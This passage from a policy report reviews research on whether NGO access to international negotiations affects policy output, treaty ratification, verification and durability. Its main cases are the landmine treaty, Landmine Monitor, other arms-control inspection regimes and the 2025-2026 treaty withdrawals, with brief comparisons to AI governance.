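Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* examines a different outcome, the number of policies an organisation adopts. The data run from 1975 to 2017 and cover 15 decision-making bodies in eight organisations, including the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Whaling Commission. Vikberg counted the outside organisations at the bodies' meetings, including business associations, and used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts.

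Overall, the number of participating organisations made no detectable difference. Ten more organisations were associated with 0.5 per cent more policies in one model and 0.1 per cent fewer in another, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But the rules of access seemed to matter. Ten more outside organisations were associated with about 4 per cent more policies where they could speak, and about 2 per cent fewer where they could only watch.

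An increase from 10 to 20 participants was also associated with a 5 per cent rise in output. The gains shrank as more joined, and above about 365 participants, further additions were associated with a fall. Most meetings had 20 to 40 outside organisations. Only the WTO's ministerial conference passed the 365 mark, in four of the years studied.

Vikberg's design is better than most in this field. The stricter models compare two bodies of the same organisation in the same year, such as the World Health Organization's assembly and its executive board, so an epidemic that makes both busier would not look like an effect of NGOs. The voting rules in these bodies also stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain a change in output.

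However, a count of policies is a poor measure of substance, because ten vague resolutions score higher than one strict rule. Blocking an agreement also counts as a failure. At the WTO conference in Cancún in 2003, NGOs strengthened the negotiating position of developing countries and the talks collapsed. Many of those NGOs may have preferred that outcome to the deal on offer.

The finding about speaking is also fragile, because the estimated effect changes sign in the strictest model when Vikberg leaves out the WTO conference. Vikberg considers that estimate unreliable, since few bodies with watching rights then remain, but the original result still depends heavily on one organisation. With only eight organisations in the sample, the usual tests probably overstate how certain any of these results are.

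### Access and ratification

*Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, covers 154 countries and 178 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2011. It records whether each country ratified each treaty in each year, and whether the treaty's text lets outside organisations, including companies, attend later meetings of the parties. Only 42 of the treaties gave any access. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, admits any qualified body unless a third of the parties present object, while a South Pacific convention against driftnet fishing admits none.

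Koubi and colleagues also scored how much access a treaty gave. They rated the range of organisations admitted and the depth of their rights, each on a scale up to 3, then added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by a number up to 1 for how permanent the access was. A treaty that lets any interested organisation speak at every meeting scores (3 + 2) × 1 = 5. One that invites a few named organisations to observe on an ad hoc basis scores (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.

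An access clause raised an average country's chance of ratifying in a given year by about three percentage points. Strong access raised it by about two points compared with weak access. For comparison, offering assistance to developing countries raised it by about seven points.

Koubi and colleagues add that the gap between strong and weak access grows to about 30 percentage points over five years. A gap of two points a year would add up to at most ten points in that time. The 30-point figure is larger because it compares the very highest and lowest access scores, using ratification rates for the early 1950s, while the two-point figure leaves out the extremes. The yearly figures are a better guide to a typical treaty.

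The study measures access to meetings held after the treaty exists, so it doesn't show whether NGOs were present when states wrote the text. Ratification also isn't a sign of ambition. In the same data, countries were less likely to ratify treaties with numerical obligations. They were more likely to ratify treaties with monitoring and enforcement, although Koubi and colleagues had expected the opposite.

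### Information in exchange for access

The best-supported explanation for NGO influence is that NGOs have information that officials need. Tallberg and colleagues take this explanation from research on lobbying in Washington and Brussels. Officials in an international organisation are often unsure what a rule would do, how the people affected would react, and whether states are obeying existing rules. They have small staffs, and without NGOs they hear about public opinion mainly through governments. NGOs collect this information and usually provide it free, but they need access to decision makers. So officials give them access, and the NGOs supply information that favours their own cause. Officials know the information is slanted but can't fully correct for it, so their decisions move somewhat towards what the NGOs want.

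To test this argument, Tallberg and colleagues approached 900 NGOs involved in five organisations and got 423 completed questionnaires. They asked how often each NGO supplied expertise and the views of affected groups, how many opportunities for access it had, and how much impact it thought it had. The answers fitted the argument for the UN's central bodies and the UN Environment Programme, but only partly for the three regional organisations. One of these was the Council of Europe, where states later negotiated the AI convention.

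The main weakness is that one person in each NGO answered all the questions. Someone who thinks highly of their organisation may overrate both the information it supplies and its influence, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Tallberg and colleagues checked for some kinds of exaggeration. NGOs funded by membership fees, which have a reason to exaggerate, did not rate themselves higher than others, and 19 interviews with UN and government officials revealed no bias towards one type of NGO. These checks would not detect a tendency to exaggerate that all NGOs share.

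*The impact of NGOs in international environmental negotiations*, an earlier conference paper by Böhmelt and Betzold (2010), concludes on theoretical grounds that NGOs mainly help by easing information problems between states. It uses a spatial bargaining model, which treats each government's position as a point on a line. Its statistical findings are nearly the same as those in the 2013 paper, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

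In an invented example, two governments would each accept a pollution cut of 40 per cent, but neither knows the other's limit. Each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other would walk out if asked for more than 20 per cent. Proposing 40 per cent would then produce an average cut of 0.4 × 40 = 16 per cent, which is less than the 20 per cent they can be sure of, so they settle on 20. An NGO that has talked to both delegations can tell them that 40 per cent is possible.

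In this example, information about the other side's position can only raise the result. Information about the problem itself could lower it, since a careful study may find that the pollution is less harmful than everyone feared. Negotiators can also discover the other side's limit without NGOs, for example by making private trial offers in closed negotiations.

Some evidence goes against the information provision mechanism. Böhmelt's *A closer look at the information provision rationale* (2012) examined which countries included civil society members (here including business lobbyists) in their delegations to the UN climate talks from 1995 to 2004. If governments invited these members for their information, they should be most common in delegations from countries whose bureaucracies are too weak to gather it. They should also be common in delegations from countries where climate change matters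 a great deal, and from democracies, where leaders face greater consequences for failure. Böhmelt concludes that the mechanism is "unlikely to apply" to these delegations.

This is a real but limited problem for the theory. The test is about why governments invite outsiders, and an adviser invited for appearances may still supply useful facts. Some cases also fit the theory better than the average does. Vanuatu, for example, has tended to appoint NGO representatives who are skilled in environmental law. *Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig 2011) reports that most members of environmental groups who joined delegations from 2009 to 2011 joined those of developing countries, which already shared their aims and benefited from their expertise.

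### Money, networks and protest

Tallberg and colleagues also tested three rival explanations for NGO influence: money, alliances with other NGOs, and mobilising the public. They found "no or mixed empirical support" for them. Even so, *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016), a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the institute of one of the survey's authors, advises NGOs to link up with others, share information and get involved early.

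The result on money may be misleading. The survey measured resources by the number of permanent staff, and covered NGOs already involved in an international organisation. About half of the NGOs that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. Other research that Tallberg and colleagues cite found that richer groups are over-represented at trade, climate and biodiversity talks. Money may determine which groups get to the meeting but matter less once they are there.

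The evidence on public pressure conflicts more directly. Rietig interviewed 28 government delegates and 11 people from environmental groups at climate talks between 2009 and 2011, collected 51 survey responses, and observed 85 meetings and demonstrations. She rates lobbyists' influence as low. Delegates told her that lobbying at the conference could not change their national position once it was settled. They also saw environmental groups as advocates for a position and discounted what they said, which is some evidence against the idea that officials will accept slanted information.

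Rietig rates the influence of protest around the 2009 Copenhagen conference as moderate to high. Demonstrators rarely influenced delegates directly, and some delegates saw them as background noise. But they attracted television coverage and raised expectations at home. About 110 heads of state came to Copenhagen, and Rietig shows from the provisional and final lists of participants that many decided to come at short notice. She thinks public pressure may also have kept the talks from ending without a result, because leaders did not want to go home with nothing.

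None of this changed what the governments agreed to. Environmental groups wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C, but the leaders chose 2°C. The protests may even have undercut the NGOs' advisers, who had access to the diplomats' draft that the heads of state set aside.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The survey probably underestimates the effect of public pressure, because NGOs reporting on their own impact can't easily tell what their share of a mass protest achieved. Rietig's high rating is for attention and attendance, but she rates the same groups' influence as low on Betsill and Corell's framework. Nikolic, using the regimes database and a few case studies, suggests that work inside and outside the negotiations can be mutually reinforcing, because NGOs with a record of credible work outside get a better hearing inside.

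### Did access come first?

In all of these studies, the correlation could arise because governments that want a strong treaty are also more likely to admit NGOs. Suppose NGOs have no effect in any of 100 negotiations. In 50 of them governments want a strong treaty, and 40 of those produce one. In the other 50 governments are reluctant, and 10 produce one. If the willing governments mostly admit NGOs and the reluctant ones mostly don't, negotiations with NGOs will produce strong treaties more often, even though the NGOs had no effect.

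| | Open to NGOs | Closed to NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Governments want a strong treaty | 40 talks, 32 strong treaties | 10 talks, 8 strong treaties |
| Governments are reluctant | 10 talks, 2 strong treaties | 40 talks, 8 strong treaties |
| Total | 50 talks, 34 strong treaties (68%) | 50 talks, 16 strong treaties (32%) |

Open talks look more than twice as successful, although NGOs contributed nothing. The difference would vanish if a researcher could compare open and closed talks among equally willing governments, but willingness before a negotiation is very hard to measure.

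Böhmelt and Betzold address this problem with a further test, three-stage least squares, which allows commitments to affect NGO participation as well as the reverse. The method works only if the researcher can find something that affects access but has no separate effect on commitments, and diplomacy offers few good candidates. They say in a note that they claim an association, not a cause. They also point out that governments often keep NGOs out of the bargains those governments care about most. If strong commitments are also hardest to get in those bargains, this exclusion further exaggerates the effect of access.

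The ratification study has a similar problem, because the negotiators who wrote the access clause also wrote the rest of the treaty. Governments that are enthusiastic about a treaty may both include such a clause and ratify quickly. Koubi and colleagues control for many other features of the treaty, and their result holds when they account for whether a country took part in the negotiations. This helps, but governments that took part can still differ greatly in how much they wanted the treaty. Vikberg's comparison of two bodies in one organisation accounts for pressures that affect both, but one body may still have attracted NGOs because its agenda was more promising that year.

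Databases of regimes and studies of ratification also leave out failed negotiations, because they cover only agreements that exist. The plastics talks, with their hundreds of observer organisations, would appear in neither. Suppose NGOs push ten open negotiations so hard that five end in strong treaties and five collapse, while ten closed ones all end in treaties, three of them strong. A database would show strong results in 100 per cent of the open cases and 30 per cent of the closed ones. With the collapses included, the open figure falls to 50 per cent, and the other half of the open talks produce no rules. If closed talks collapse more often, leaving out the failures would instead make closed talks look more successful than they are. Vikberg's data are less affected, because a body that agrees on little in a given year stays in the sample with a low count.

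Together, the studies make it fairly unlikely that NGO access generally weakens environmental agreements. They are much weaker evidence that letting NGOs into a particular negotiation would strengthen the resulting agreement. Some of the correlation is probably causal, since it is plausible that NGOs trade information for access and the survey supports this, but we don't know how much.

### Outside environmental politics

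Koubi and colleagues describe environmental politics as more open to NGOs than human rights, finance or security. The science is often uncertain, and governments may not know where their own interests lie, so outside knowledge is valuable. Koubi and colleagues expect similar results for trade and human rights treaties, but don't mention security. Vikberg's review of earlier work finds that the positive results come mostly from environmental policy, with some from human rights and security, while studies of the WTO, the European Union and international organisations in general often find no effect or a negative one. Some of this work finds that consultation slows decisions, including in crises, which would be a serious drawback in regulating a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

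The sizes of the effects therefore probably don't carry over to security or AI. The mechanism may, so it matters who holds the information that governments lack. Conservation groups can count animals without a government's permission. In the cluster munition talks, Norwegian People's Aid could survey the harm the bomblets had done in Lebanon. It is much harder for an NGO to learn about a secret weapons programme, and the governments that run such programmes already know what weapons they have.

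The companies that build frontier AI hold much of the relevant knowledge about it. Outside researchers can test a model that is on sale, but they can study its training, or an unreleased model, only if the company lets them. So the exchange of information for access may favour companies over civil society. In the survey by Tallberg and colleagues, for-profit groups rated their own influence about the same as non-profit groups rated theirs. On AI, NGOs could still offer information such as evidence of harm to users, the public's views, or news of what other delegations would accept, which is most useful to governments with few staff.

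NGOs' influence may also depend on the type of agreement. Rietig agrees with Betsill that NGOs have less influence over follow-up protocols, which require specific pledges, than over abstract declarations that each government can interpret for itself. If that holds for AI, campaigners would find it easier to get a principle into a declaration than a limit on AI development into a treaty.

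## Does participation make verification stronger or weaker?

Austria's first draft of the landmine treaty would have let inspectors visit any place under a party's control. By September 1997 governments had replaced these inspections with annual self-reporting and a slow procedure for questioning one another. NGOs then created their own monitoring project, which has published a report every year since 1999. The treaties with the strongest formal checks came from negotiations in which campaigners played a much smaller role, though their smaller role is probably not why the checks were strong.

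### How the inspections disappeared

Under Austria's draft, any party could demand an inspection of a party it suspected. As Walkling describes it, a Board of Eminent Experts would decide whether the request was frivolous or abusive and whether the evidence was sufficient. If satisfied, it would order the inspection within 24 hours of receiving the request. These inspections were the most unpopular part of the draft at the Vienna meeting in February 1997. Some delegates feared intrusion by foreign inspectors, and others doubted that anyone could enforce such a regime.

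Walkling reports that no delegate supported verification of any kind. Maslen and Herby instead report that some governments wanted little or no verification, while others worried about their security and wanted checks like those in earlier disarmament agreements. Maslen and Herby are probably right, because Germany then offered to host a meeting on verification alone, which it would have been unlikely to do if no government was interested. At that meeting, held near Bonn in April, 121 countries discussed a German paper on the options but reached no consensus.

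The governments disagreed partly about what kind of treaty they were writing. At the Brussels conference in June, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland said the treaty was mainly humanitarian, so detailed verification was not essential and might even discourage states from joining. Uruguay wanted effective checks so that the treaty would not become just an expression of good intentions. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, had argued in Vienna that mined countries in Central America would report openly because they wanted help with clearance, so cooperation would work better than trying to catch violators.

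The ICRC wanted an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but it urged governments not to let verification stand in the way of the ban. It noted that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons without any verification. The ICBL had asked governments for detailed reports, but the main demands it published that February did not include inspections.

There is little sign that campaigners got rid of the inspections or fought hard to keep them. But they may have weakened the case for inspections indirectly. They had spent years persuading governments to treat mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one, and Norway and its allies used that idea to argue against detailed verification.

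### Reports and requests for clarification

Article 7 of the treaty requires each party to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then by 30 April every year. The report covers stockpiles, mined areas, progress in destroying mines, and mines kept for training. Cambodia's *Updated Information Provided in Accordance with Article 7, Paragraph 2* (2026) covers 2025 and reached the UN on deadline day. Governments have filed these reports every year since 1999, but in many recent years roughly half of the parties have not filed one. The treaty does not assign anyone to check the reports on the ground.

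Under Article 8, a party that suspects another of a violation can request clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first party can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. It can also ask for a special meeting, which takes place if a third of the parties agree (56 of the current 166). The meeting can then send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, by majority vote if necessary. The experts can stay in the country for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site.

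States have hardly ever used this procedure. On 24 July 2025, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told its UN ambassador to request clarification from Cambodia about mines on their shared border. This was Thailand's first request, and probably the first by any party in the 26 years since the treaty took effect. According to the Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025), the request concerned incidents on 16 and 23 July. The Secretary-General replied on 31 July, the Mission reports, offering to pass the request on and inviting Thailand to send more information. Mine Action Review's *Thailand* reports that Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines that injured 13 soldiers between July 2025 and February 2026.

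Cambodia denies laying any mines. In December 2025 Thailand's foreign minister said that observers from the regional bloc ASEAN had confirmed the mines were freshly laid, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The minister also asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. In February 2026 Cambodia's mine authority pointed out that decades of conflict had already contaminated the border, according to AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026).

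On 3 December 2026, at a meeting of the parties in Geneva, Cambodia said it would cooperate with a mission under Article 8, the Cambodian news site CEN (2026) reports. Cambodia also complained that Thailand had controlled the sites and the evidence alone for nearly a year or longer. Although both countries were willing, no mission appears to have gone in the 16 months since Thailand first asked for one. A mission would now be harder to carry out, because mines rust, soil settles, and one side has controlled the evidence.

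### How Landmine Monitor works

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to check on the treaty independently of governments. According to the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an editorial team of 12 wrote that edition, with contributions from more than a dozen researchers who covered over 30 countries. They collect public information, including the Article 7 reports, and get more from governments, deminers and other NGOs. They sometimes visit affected countries but do not report from war zones.

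A committee from five NGOs reviews the text together with the editorial team's leaders and senior ICBL staff. The Monitor also invites governments to send corrections. This is a real check, but it is not independent, because everyone on the committee belongs to the campaign. One Human Rights Watch researcher both sat on the committee and worked on the chapter about mine use.

Ten governments, including the Holy See, and private donors paid for the 2025 edition. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, restricted its money to subjects such as casualties and clearance, so it did not fund the research on mine use, production and transfers. The operation is cheap by arms control standards. The inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500 people, and the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban costs well over $100 million a year.

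Some of the Monitor's findings come from comparing what governments report with what they promised. Greece and Ukraine are in violation because they still hold stockpiles, which Greece should have destroyed by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010. The 2025 edition also lists 62 parties that keep mines for training. Bangladesh and Finland each hold more than 12,000, and another 21 states hold more than 1,000. Negotiators failed to agree on a maximum, so publicity is the main pressure on these governments to keep fewer.

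Other findings go beyond what the governments concerned have reported. The 2025 edition describes increasing indications that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines, and cites Ukrainian social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals there are making them. It also found that Iran was advertising mines for export and that armed groups were using mines in ten countries that are parties to the treaty.

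The Monitor also covers the 31 states outside the treaty, including Russia and Myanmar, whose government forces have used mines extensively. The inspectors proposed in Austria's draft would have had no right to enter those states, so in this respect the NGO project reaches further. But the Monitor can only publish what it finds, and its 2025 edition calls other parties' public reaction to recent threats to the treaty "relatively muted".

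The latest edition, published in November 2026, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, according to the English version of Human Rights Watch's *Mines terrestres* (2026). That is about 10 per cent more than the 6,279 in the previous edition. Both totals include casualties from other leftover explosives, so they measure harm to civilians and soldiers better than they measure compliance with the treaty. Many of the victims also stepped on mines that were laid long ago or made by armed groups.

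Wars make even the casualty count uncertain. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) published preliminary figures for 2025 of 1,602 casualties in Syria and 745 in Myanmar. It warned that research was still in progress. The count for Myanmar in 2024 was 2,029. The country's civil war had not ended, so the lower figure probably reflected missing reports more than a real fall in casualties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names Myanmar, along with Syria, as a main reason for the high final total.

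The Monitor describes itself as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". It cannot search a military depot, so it would probably miss a stockpile that a government never used or mentioned. It may also establish that a mine exploded but not who laid it. In Geneva, Cambodia defended itself by saying that the reports Thailand relied on, including Landmine Monitor, did not identify who had placed the mines.

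### Treaties with inspectors

Three other treaties have much stronger formal checks than the landmine treaty. The table compares how each one handles a suspicious site.

| Treaty | Who designed the checks | How an inspection starts |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Government negotiators | Either side could visit sites on an agreed list at short notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Governments, after trials at company plants | A party asks, and three quarters of a 41-member council must object to stop it |
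| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Scientists whom governments nominated, then negotiators | 30 of 51 council members must approve, once the treaty is in force |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Government negotiators | A majority of parties voting at a meeting must approve |

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty in closed talks in Geneva. It eliminated all of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and bases, and the other side's inspectors checked the lists. The inspectors then watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. For 13 years they could check large loads leaving the gates. At Votkinsk this mattered because the factory still made a permitted missile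 whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

The peace movements of the early 1980s had campaigned against these missiles, but they had no part in writing the inspection rules. The American agencies and contractors that ran secret sites had more influence. The United States had demanded the right to inspect any site at any time, but backed away in 1987 when the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, partly because these agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their facilities.

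The Chemical Weapons Convention posed a different problem, because ordinary factories use chemicals that can also go into weapons. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at chemical plants while they were still negotiating. Companies hosted these trials, knowing that the final rules would apply to them. Negotiators learned from the trials how long an inspection takes, which records are useful and what a company considers a trade secret.

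Practice inspections, including British ones at military sites, also led to a compromise called managed access. A host can cover up equipment or switch off a screen, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. This protects the host's secrets, but it can also help a host hide violations. Even so, the convention's inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in 2023. But in the convention's first 25 years, no party asked for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, even though one is much harder to block than a mission under the landmine treaty. Governments seem reluctant to accuse one another formally, whatever the procedure.

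Scientists built much of the verification system for the nuclear test ban before the treaty existed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists. Over the next 20 years they worked out how stations in different countries could exchange and combine their data, and tested the system in three large international trials. Governments already knew roughly what such a network could detect when they began to negotiate the treaty in 1994.

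The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the ocean and the air, and radioactive particles or gas. The network has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, although the treaty has not entered into force. On-site inspections cannot take place until it does.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

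On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites in each other's countries. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, helped organise the project, and American university seismologists did much of the technical work. By July the first instruments were running in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The two organisations later set up stations around the American site in Nevada.

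Distance matters because the signal from a small explosion is weak. By a common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock, a one-kiloton test registers at about magnitude 4.45, and each tenfold reduction in yield lowers that by 0.75. A country could set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which might muffle the signal by a factor of up to about 70, making one kiloton look like 14 tonnes, or about magnitude 3.1. Stations on other continents could easily miss a signal that small, but stations a few hundred kilometres away are much more likely to record it.

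In September 1987 the scientists recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes in Kazakhstan to learn how well the local rock carried seismic signals. It carried them well, and there was little background noise. This strengthened the case that a network inside the Soviet Union could detect quite small tests, which officials opposed to a test ban had disputed.

The project did not verify a ban. When it began, the Soviet Union had stopped testing under its own moratorium, so there were no Soviet tests to record. After testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. The NGO had got closer than any American official, but it could take recordings only when the Soviet authorities allowed it.

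The main effect of the 1986 monitoring was political. Soviet leaders, who had treated American inspectors as potential spies in 1963, let American scientists put instruments near their most important test site. Supporters of a test ban in Congress could point to this as evidence that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its own soil. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year suspension of funding for all but the smallest American tests, but the measure did not become law.

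In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for doing so under two treaties from the 1970s. The NGO project probably made this easier by setting a precedent. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had his own reasons to accept inspections, and accepted them on missiles and troop movements too, so the project can be only part of the explanation.

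### What outsiders can see

These cases mostly suggest that outside monitors do well when a violation leaves traces in public and badly when the evidence stays inside a secured site. People in the area know when a mine has injured someone, and any university with a good seismometer can record a large nuclear test. But outsiders can't see a spare missile in a shed or a crate of mines in a depot. Most evidence about AI development is also out of public view, on the computers of a few companies.

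In Syria, civil society helped investigate chemical attacks but could not establish whether the government had declared its whole stockpile. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Doctors, rescue workers and NGOs collected videos, samples and witness accounts from later attacks, and international investigators used some of this material. Official inspectors, who had access to documents and sites, found gaps in the declaration that they could not resolve for years.

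The public can detect nuclear tests only above a certain size. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests that broke the "zero-yield" standard. Russia denied it. Seismometers outside the test site are unlikely to settle an accusation like this, because the explosions would be too weak.

The rule needs one qualification, because a trace may be visible to everyone without showing who was responsible. The location of a nuclear test usually shows who conducted it, since few governments could carry out a test on another's territory. In the Thai case, even good access to the victims and the minefield may not be enough to identify who laid the mines, because the border is disputed.

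The two parties to the missile treaty accepted resident inspectors because each feared that the other would gain a serious advantage by hiding missiles. Few governments in Oslo had to fear a neighbour's hidden landmines in the same way, and most would probably have refused intrusive inspections even if the ICBL had not taken part. Without the ICBL, they would also have had no Landmine Monitor. The comparison therefore does not show that keeping campaigners out produces stronger checks.

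It is fairly clear that technical experts have shaped formal verification rules more than campaigners have. The test ban is the best example, and the trials at chemical plants are another. But most of these experts worked for governments or companies or had been nominated by governments, so their influence is weak evidence of what civil society can do. The campaigners' largest contribution to verification is Landmine Monitor, which they built after the landmine treaty was finished, and the treaty gives it no formal role.

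The Kazakhstan project is harder to classify, because NRDC was a campaign group that wanted a test ban and also had the scientific staff and contacts to study how to monitor one. In July 1989, NRDC and the Soviet Academy took radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and detected a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile. The US Navy had long resisted limits on such missiles, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify them.

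## Do treaties shaped by campaigners last longer?

No state left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years, but five states, all bordering Russia, left between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Treaties that great powers negotiated in private have not clearly lasted longer, as three of the best known have ended since 2002.

A treaty can last in three ways. States can stay in it, its members can obey it, and states outside it can avoid doing what it forbids. One can happen without the others. Ukraine is still a party to the landmine treaty but has used mines in its war with Russia. The United States never joined, yet it used almost no mines between 1991 and 2025.

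### The landmine treaty's results

The Mine Ban Treaty had 122 signatories in December 1997 and 166 parties by late 2025. Five states have since left and Lebanon has joined, bringing the total to 162 (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). Membership had nearly stopped growing long before the withdrawals. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), no state joined between December 2017 and March 2025.

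Members have complied best with the treaty's requirement to destroy stockpiles. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Clearing mined land has been slower. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five states have finished since then. Of the 32 with deadlines still running, 26 have been at work for 20 years or more, although the treaty's normal limit is ten. This is mostly legal, because the parties can grant extensions. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

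More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines. The Monitor's 2025 list has 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively making or developing mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with this fall and with a virtual end to the trade. Trade may have declined more because of the treaty's wide membership than because of stigma, since some 160 governments have promised not to buy mines and exporters have few customers left.

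Recorded casualties fell to about 3,400 in 2013, more than doubled within three years as wars spread, and were 6,929 in 2025. In *Truly Barbaric Number of People Killed or Maimed by Landmines*, Corbett (2025) quotes 165,724 casualties since 1999, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was worse than average. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, which are closer to the treaty's subject, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540.

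Much of the harm from mines happens in countries that never joined the treaty. ABC News reports 1,891 casualties for 2025 in Myanmar, the highest number of any country for the third year in a row, and 1,602 in Syria. Together they account for half the world total. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999. The high total is therefore partly due to countries staying outside the treaty, though armed groups also laid mines in ten member countries in 2024 and 2025.

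### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports that they cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus, and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their armed forces. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April, but said the country faced no immediate military threat.

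| State | Exit took effect | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2025 |

Some military leaders in the countries leaving the landmine treaty had recently seen no need to leave. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving, because they had "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". In December 2024 the head of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could meet its military objectives inside the treaty. The Finnish military took a similar view in 2022. Finland's government reviewed the question again in early 2025 but did not publish the result, so the advice may have changed.

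A commentary on ReliefWeb argues that governments withdrew mainly to show that they would do everything possible to defend their countries. But they also seem to want the mines. Lithuania planned to start producing them in cooperation with Finland in early 2026, as Brussels Signal (2025) reports, and Poland plans to produce them too. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* says that the Finnish military would begin training conscripts in 2026 to use the mines.

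Article 20 of the treaty allows any party to leave after giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons. If that party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its exit does not take effect until the conflict is over. In Oslo the United States wanted a right to withdraw in a national emergency but did not get it. Delaying the exit makes the treaty harder to abandon in wartime, but also gives a government that expects war a reason to leave early.

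Campaigners tried to stop the withdrawals, but none of the five governments reversed its decision. In June 2025 the ICBL delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe. A group of 101 Nobel laureates issued an appeal, and so did 21 prominent people including Lloyd Axworthy, the former Canadian minister who had called for the treaty in 1996. At least 22 parties, the African Group, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General also expressed concern.

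The five states' earlier public support for the treaty was a poor guide to what they would do. All of them had regularly attended its meetings and voted for the yearly UN resolution promoting it. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, and less than six months later it announced that it was preparing to leave.

The remaining parties responded mildly at their December 2025 meeting, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak.

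### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not use Article 20 because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. According to a draft law, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. Ukraine had already accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States, which announced two transfers in November and December 2024.

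The Ukrainian government relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined the landmine treaty trusting the security assurances that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it in 1994, and that the invasion had destroyed this basis.

The ICBL replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", bars reservations, and does not let a state leave in wartime, so war is exactly the situation its drafters had in mind. The campaign also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. That claim is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves open questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The rest of the case is strong, and the other parties agreed with its conclusion in December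 2025, when they declared that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Ukraine did not attend that meeting. The parties asked it to "further engage" with them but had no practical way to make it stop using mines. So Ukraine still counts as a member, although it has openly set aside the treaty's central rule.

### Cluster munitions and the International Criminal Court

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, which had been in force for less than 15 years. Its exit took effect in March 2025, nine months before it left the landmine treaty. It left both for much the same reason.

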